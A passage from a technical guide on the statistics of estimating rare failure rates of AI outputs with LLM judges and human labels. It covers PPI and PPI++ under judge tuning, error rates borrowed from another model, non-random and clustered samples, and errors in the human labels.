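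### Tuning the judge on the labelled set

PPI assumes that the judge's mean error is the same, on average, in the labelled and judged sets. That stops being true once someone uses the labelled set to improve the judge.

An evaluator uses Judge A (s = 0.8, f = 0.05) and 300 human labels to estimate a failure rate whose true value is 1%. The evaluator reads the 15 or so false alarms in the labelled set and adds exceptions to the judge's prompt that remove ten of them. On new outputs, the exceptions remove only a third of the false alarms. The flag rate in the judged set is then 4.1%, but the mean error in the labelled set is only about 1.5 points, so plain PPI subtracts too little and gives about 2.6%. With 10,000 judged outputs, a typical 95% interval runs from just above 1% to 4.2%, which narrowly excludes the true rate. PPI++ gives about 1.5%, because its weight is only about 0.3.

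The new prompt is better. On fresh labels, its mean error would average 3.1 points, and plain PPI would again average 1%. In the extreme case, a classifier memorizes the labelled set and makes no errors on it, so the correction is zero and plain PPI returns the raw flag rate.

Song and colleagues used a dataset of 46,418 house prices to test what happens when the model is trained on the same labelled homes that PPI uses. They trained a model to predict prices, then used PPI with 1,000 labelled homes to estimate how price relates to income, night-time lights and road length. When those 1,000 homes made up half of the training data, nominal 90% intervals for three of the four regression coefficients contained the true value only 47% to 54% of the time. The intervals were about a third as wide as those from the labelled homes alone. PPI++ did no better. When the same homes made up 4% of the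 training data, coverage was 92% to 93%. Training on separate homes kept coverage close to 90% throughout.

The simplest fix is to tune the judge on one set of human labels and correct it with another. Arawjo recommends splitting off the tuning set at random before anyone looks at the data, or collecting it in a pilot. Even adjusting the prompt after glancing at a few disagreements counts as tuning. An evaluator who uses 100 of 300 labels for tuning gets intervals about 22% wider if the judge doesn't improve, so the tuning has to improve the judge enough to make up for that.

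Cross-fitting avoids setting labels aside. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a version for judges trained on the human labels:

1. Divide the labelled set at random into K parts, often ten.
2. Train K judges, each on all parts except one.
3. Average the K judges' flag rates on the judged set.
4. Measure each judge's errors on the part it did not see, average these errors over the whole labelled set, and subtract the result.

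The cross-fitted estimate is unbiased because no judge is tested on its own training labels. On the rainforest data, cross-fitting gave narrower intervals than training on part of the labels and correcting with the rest, and the widths varied less between random splits. But in the housing study, when the model had only three weak predictors, cross-fitted intervals were sometimes wider than those from the labelled homes alone.

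Cross-fitting suits steps that a computer can repeat from scratch, such as training a classifier, choosing a threshold or running an automatic prompt optimizer. A person who rewrites a prompt after reading all 300 outputs can't forget what they read, so a hand-tuned prompt needs fresh labels.

Perfect agreement between the judge and the human labels also calls for caution, because PPI then treats the judge as flawless. Arawjo suggests adding two invented outputs to the labelled set, one false alarm and one miss. In the earlier example with 300 clean labels and a flag rate of 0.1%, this raises the top of the interval from 0.14% to about 1.0%, close to the bound from human labels alone. The added outputs allow for judge errors that the sample missed by chance, but they do not undo the effects of tuning.

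### Borrowing error rates from another model

Lee and colleagues recommend the Rogan–Gladen correction for reusing an old labelled set if the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler examines what happens when an evaluator measures those rates on one model and applies them to another.

Suppose the evaluator measures s_B and f_B on model B, and uses them to correct the flag rate of model A, whose true rates are s_A and f_A. With many labels, the estimate of A's failure rate is off by

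[θ_A(s_A − s_B) + (1 − θ_A)(f_A − f_B)] / (s_B − f_B).

(This formula is converted from Fiedler's, which codes 1 as "correct".) The numerator is the change in model A's flag rate caused by the judge behaving differently on the two models. Dividing by s_B − f_B magnifies it, especially for a weak judge. When failures are rare, the false-alarm term dominates. In the earlier example with Judge A and a true failure rate of 1%, a false-alarm rate one point higher added 1.3 points to the estimate. A sensitivity ten points lower would subtract only 0.13 points.

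PPI++ has the same problem if its labels also come from model B, because it is unbiased only with the Rogan–Gladen weight when the two models' failure rates differ.

Fiedler simulated two models whose accuracy differed by five points, with a judge that was better at assessing one than the other. When s − f was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, applying the same correction to both gave more bias and lower coverage than using the raw judge counts. PPI++ with human labels for each model stayed comparatively stable.

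Fiedler then compared two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the right answer. The true labels came from the answer key. The shared correction used labels for Qwen's responses only.

| Method | Gemma's failure rate | Qwen's failure rate | Gemma minus Qwen, with 95% interval (points) |
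|---|---|---|---|
| True rates | 23.4% | 28.2% | −4.8 |
| Raw judge counts | 30.1% | 17.4% | +12.7 (7.9 to 17.3) |
| Correction with Qwen's error rates | 75.6% | 42.3% | +33.0 (19.4 to 49.3) |
| PPI++ with labels from each model | 19.3% | 34.2% | −14.9 (−23.7 to −5.9) |

(The estimates are medians over resampled data, so the differences do not match exactly.)

Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it far behind Qwen, with an interval for the difference that excluded zero. The judge wrongly flagged about 25% of Gemma's correct answers and only 1% of Qwen's. With the measured rates, the bias formula gives an error of 46 points, which accounts for most of the 52-point error in Gemma's estimate. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also produced a confident result in the wrong direction. PPI++ got the direction right but exaggerated the gap, and its interval did not contain the true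 difference.

Fiedler recommends checking whether s − f differs between the models before sharing error rates, but passing this check does not ensure that the shared correction is accurate. On biology, the evaluator would have seen a difference, because its 95% interval was well away from zero. On mathematics questions the interval included zero, yet the shared correction still put Gemma's failure rate 8.9 points above Qwen's, with an interval of 3.0 to 15.6, when the true rates were almost equal.

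The check is weaker still when failures are rare. Suppose people label 300 outputs from each of two models, and Judge A has a false-alarm rate of 5% on both. The 95% interval for the difference between those rates is about ±3.5 points, which corresponds to an error of up to 4.6 points in the estimated failure rate. An evaluator with labels from both models would do better to use them for PPI++.

### Labels that are not a random sample

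People often label whatever is convenient, such as user complaints, outputs from a red-team exercise or items in a moderation queue. Leipus (2026) notes in *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms* that when a platform deliberately over-samples suspicious items, the failure rate in the sample can differ from the true rate by orders of magnitude. The weights from the previous section correct this if every output had a known, nonzero chance of selection, but nobody can calculate such weights for user complaints.

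A random sample can also become unrepresentative when reviewers skip difficult items. Suppose long transcripts make up a tenth of the pool and fail 5.5% of the time, while the other outputs fail 0.5% of the time, so the overall failure rate is 1%. If reviewers skip every long transcript, the human-only estimate averages 0.5%.

The judge may not help much. If Judge A is equally good on long and short outputs, its flag rate is slightly higher in the judged set than in the labelled set, and the plain PPI estimate recovers to about 0.9%. But PPI++ gives the judge a weight of only about 0.07, so its estimate stays near 0.5%. If the judge catches only 20% of the failures in long transcripts, even plain PPI gives 0.55%. The flag rates in the two sets are then 5.38% and 5.42%, a difference far too small to detect with a few hundred labels.

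In the housing study, Song and colleagues also made homes above a price threshold two, five or ten times as likely to have a label. Every method gave biased estimates, including the one that used only true prices. Song and colleagues recommend comparing the labelled and unlabelled items on everything the evaluator can observe, but these comparisons can't rule out a difference in the unobserved labels.

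The evaluator should draw the list of outputs in advance and record every skipped item. If reviewers skip 30 of 300 outputs and find one failure among the other 270, the sample's failure rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 10.3%. A better option is to pick ten of the 30 at random, give reviewers enough time to label them properly, and count each result three times.

### Several outputs per prompt

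If the prompts are a random sample, labelling ten outputs from each of 30 prompts still gives an unbiased estimate, but these 300 labels can carry less information than 300 independent ones.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, which is how many times larger the variance is than for independent labels. With m outputs per prompt and a correlation r between the labels of two outputs from the same prompt, it is

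1 + (m − 1)r.

Dividing the number of labels by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent labels:

| How the evaluator collects 300 labels | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 prompts, one output each | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 100 prompts, three outputs each | 250 | 188 | 100 |
| 30 prompts, ten outputs each | 158 | 81 | 30 |

With r = 0.3 and ten outputs per prompt, the correct interval is 1.9 times as wide as the textbook one.

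Suppose that one of the 30 prompts produces ten failures and the others produce none. Treating the outputs as independent gives 10 failures in 300 and an exact 95% upper bound of about 5.6%. Counting prompts instead gives one failure in 30 and a bound of about 15%. If there are no failures, the bound is 1% for 300 independent outputs and 9.5% for 30 prompts. A sample with no failures gives no information about r, so only the 9.5% bound is safe without further assumptions.

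The loss varies widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026) studied which people language models mention in their answers and found a within-prompt correlation of 0.258. With 20 outputs per prompt, 2,400 outputs carried as much information as 407 independent ones. By contrast, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found almost no loss in Chatbot Arena data, where people rarely reuse a prompt.

The evaluator can get a valid interval by averaging the results for each prompt and treating the prompts as the sample. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites the same advice from Miller's 2024 work on error bars for evaluations. For PPI, this means averaging the judge's errors within each prompt, then calculating the variance between prompts. The paper also cites a common guideline of at least about 50 groups (here, prompts), because the usual variance estimates tend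 to be too low with fewer. If the evaluator hasn't yet chosen which outputs to label, labelling one output from each of 300 prompts avoids the problem.

Running the judge several times on one output creates the same kind of dependence. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an item by the same model carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings on one benchmark. In the MMLU-Pro study, Fiedler ran Mistral Large five times per answer and averaged the verdicts before applying PPI++. Counting each run separately would have overstated the size of the judged set and made the weight too large.

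### Errors in the human labels

PPI corrects the judge towards the human labels, so it carries over any mistakes in them. If reviewers flag 0.5% of acceptable outputs by mistake and miss no failures, the rate they report is θ + 0.5% × (1 − θ):

| True failure rate | Rate from human labels | Human rate divided by true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20.4% | 1.02 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 1.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 6 |
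| 0.01% | 0.51% | 51 |

Suppose human reviewers catch nearly every failure but wrongly flag about 0.5% of acceptable outputs. If the true failure rate is 20%, these errors barely distort the estimate. If it is 0.1%, the reviewers report a rate of about 0.6%, and five out of six of the failures they report are false alarms. Collecting more human labels narrows the confidence interval around 0.6% without moving it closer to the true rate.

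When reviewers miss failures, both the estimated failure rate and its upper bound are too low. If they find no failures in 300 outputs but miss 30% of those that occur, the correct 95% upper bound is 1.4% instead of 0.99%.

When failures are rare, rechecking the reported failures takes little work. In the 0.1% example, reviewers would mark about 60 of 10,000 outputs as failures. A second reviewer with the same false-alarm rate and independent mistakes would confirm almost none of the false alarms, bringing the reported rate close to 0.1%. But if the second reviewer repeats 40% of the first reviewer's false alarms, the reported rate is still 0.3%, three times the true rate.

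Reviewing reported failures a second time won't uncover the ones the first reviewer missed, and it can remove real failures. If two reviewers each independently catch 80% of failures, both will flag only 64% of them. To find missed failures, somebody has to re-read outputs that reviewers called acceptable.

Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, give a way to correct errors in human labels without having an expert check every item. Two reviewers label a random sample, and an expert adjudicator rules on a random part of it. Items on which the reviewers disagree can have a higher chance of selection, but items on which they agree must have some chance too. A statistical model predicts the expert's verdict from the other information, and the expert's verdicts are used to correct the model's errors, with each checked item weighted by one over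 its chance of selection. The corrected human labels are then used to correct the automated ones, so the method in effect applies the PPI correction twice.

They tested it on simulated data with 50,000 items, of which about 43% were positive. Two reviewers labelled a tenth of the items, and the expert ruled on 10% or 25% of those. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true share:

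| Reviewers and classifier | Majority vote treated as truth | With partial adjudication |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 82% | 95% |
| Medium | 57% | 95% |
| Poor | 43% | 94% |

The majority vote had little bias on average. Coverage was probably low because each simulated team of reviewers had its own habits, which shifted the result up or down, and the intervals did not account for this. The valid intervals were wider, about 2.5 times as wide in the middle row.

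Partial adjudication can be very imprecise when failures are rare. If the expert re-reads 5% of the outputs that reviewers passed and finds one missed failure, that failure counts as 20. In a sample of 300 labelled outputs, this adds 6.7 percentage points to the estimated failure rate.

Adding more votes does not remove mistakes that reviewers share. Chew and Williams found that majority voting failed to correct their regression estimates because both reviewers found the same items hard. Adjudication also fails if the expert is wrong. When Chew and Williams made the expert wrong on an average of 5% of items, in a pattern related to the quantity under study, coverage for a regression coefficient fell from about 94% to 78%. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) proposes replacing one perfect label with several fallible human labels, but the method relies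 on assumptions that the study design does not guarantee.

The worst case is a failure that the judge, the reviewers and the expert all miss, such as a subtle security flaw in code that looks correct. If 40% of failures are like this and the human labels contain no other errors, every estimate based on those labels converges to 60% of the true failure rate as more labels are collected.

Reviewers can find such failures only with better evidence, such as the result of running the code or a trusted reference answer. The evaluator can also mix known failures into the review queue to estimate what share the reviewers miss, although planted failures may be easier to spot than real ones. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted failures, the true failure rate may be about 1.4 times the rate they report. But with so few planted failures, the 95% interval for their catch rate runs from about 46% to 88%.
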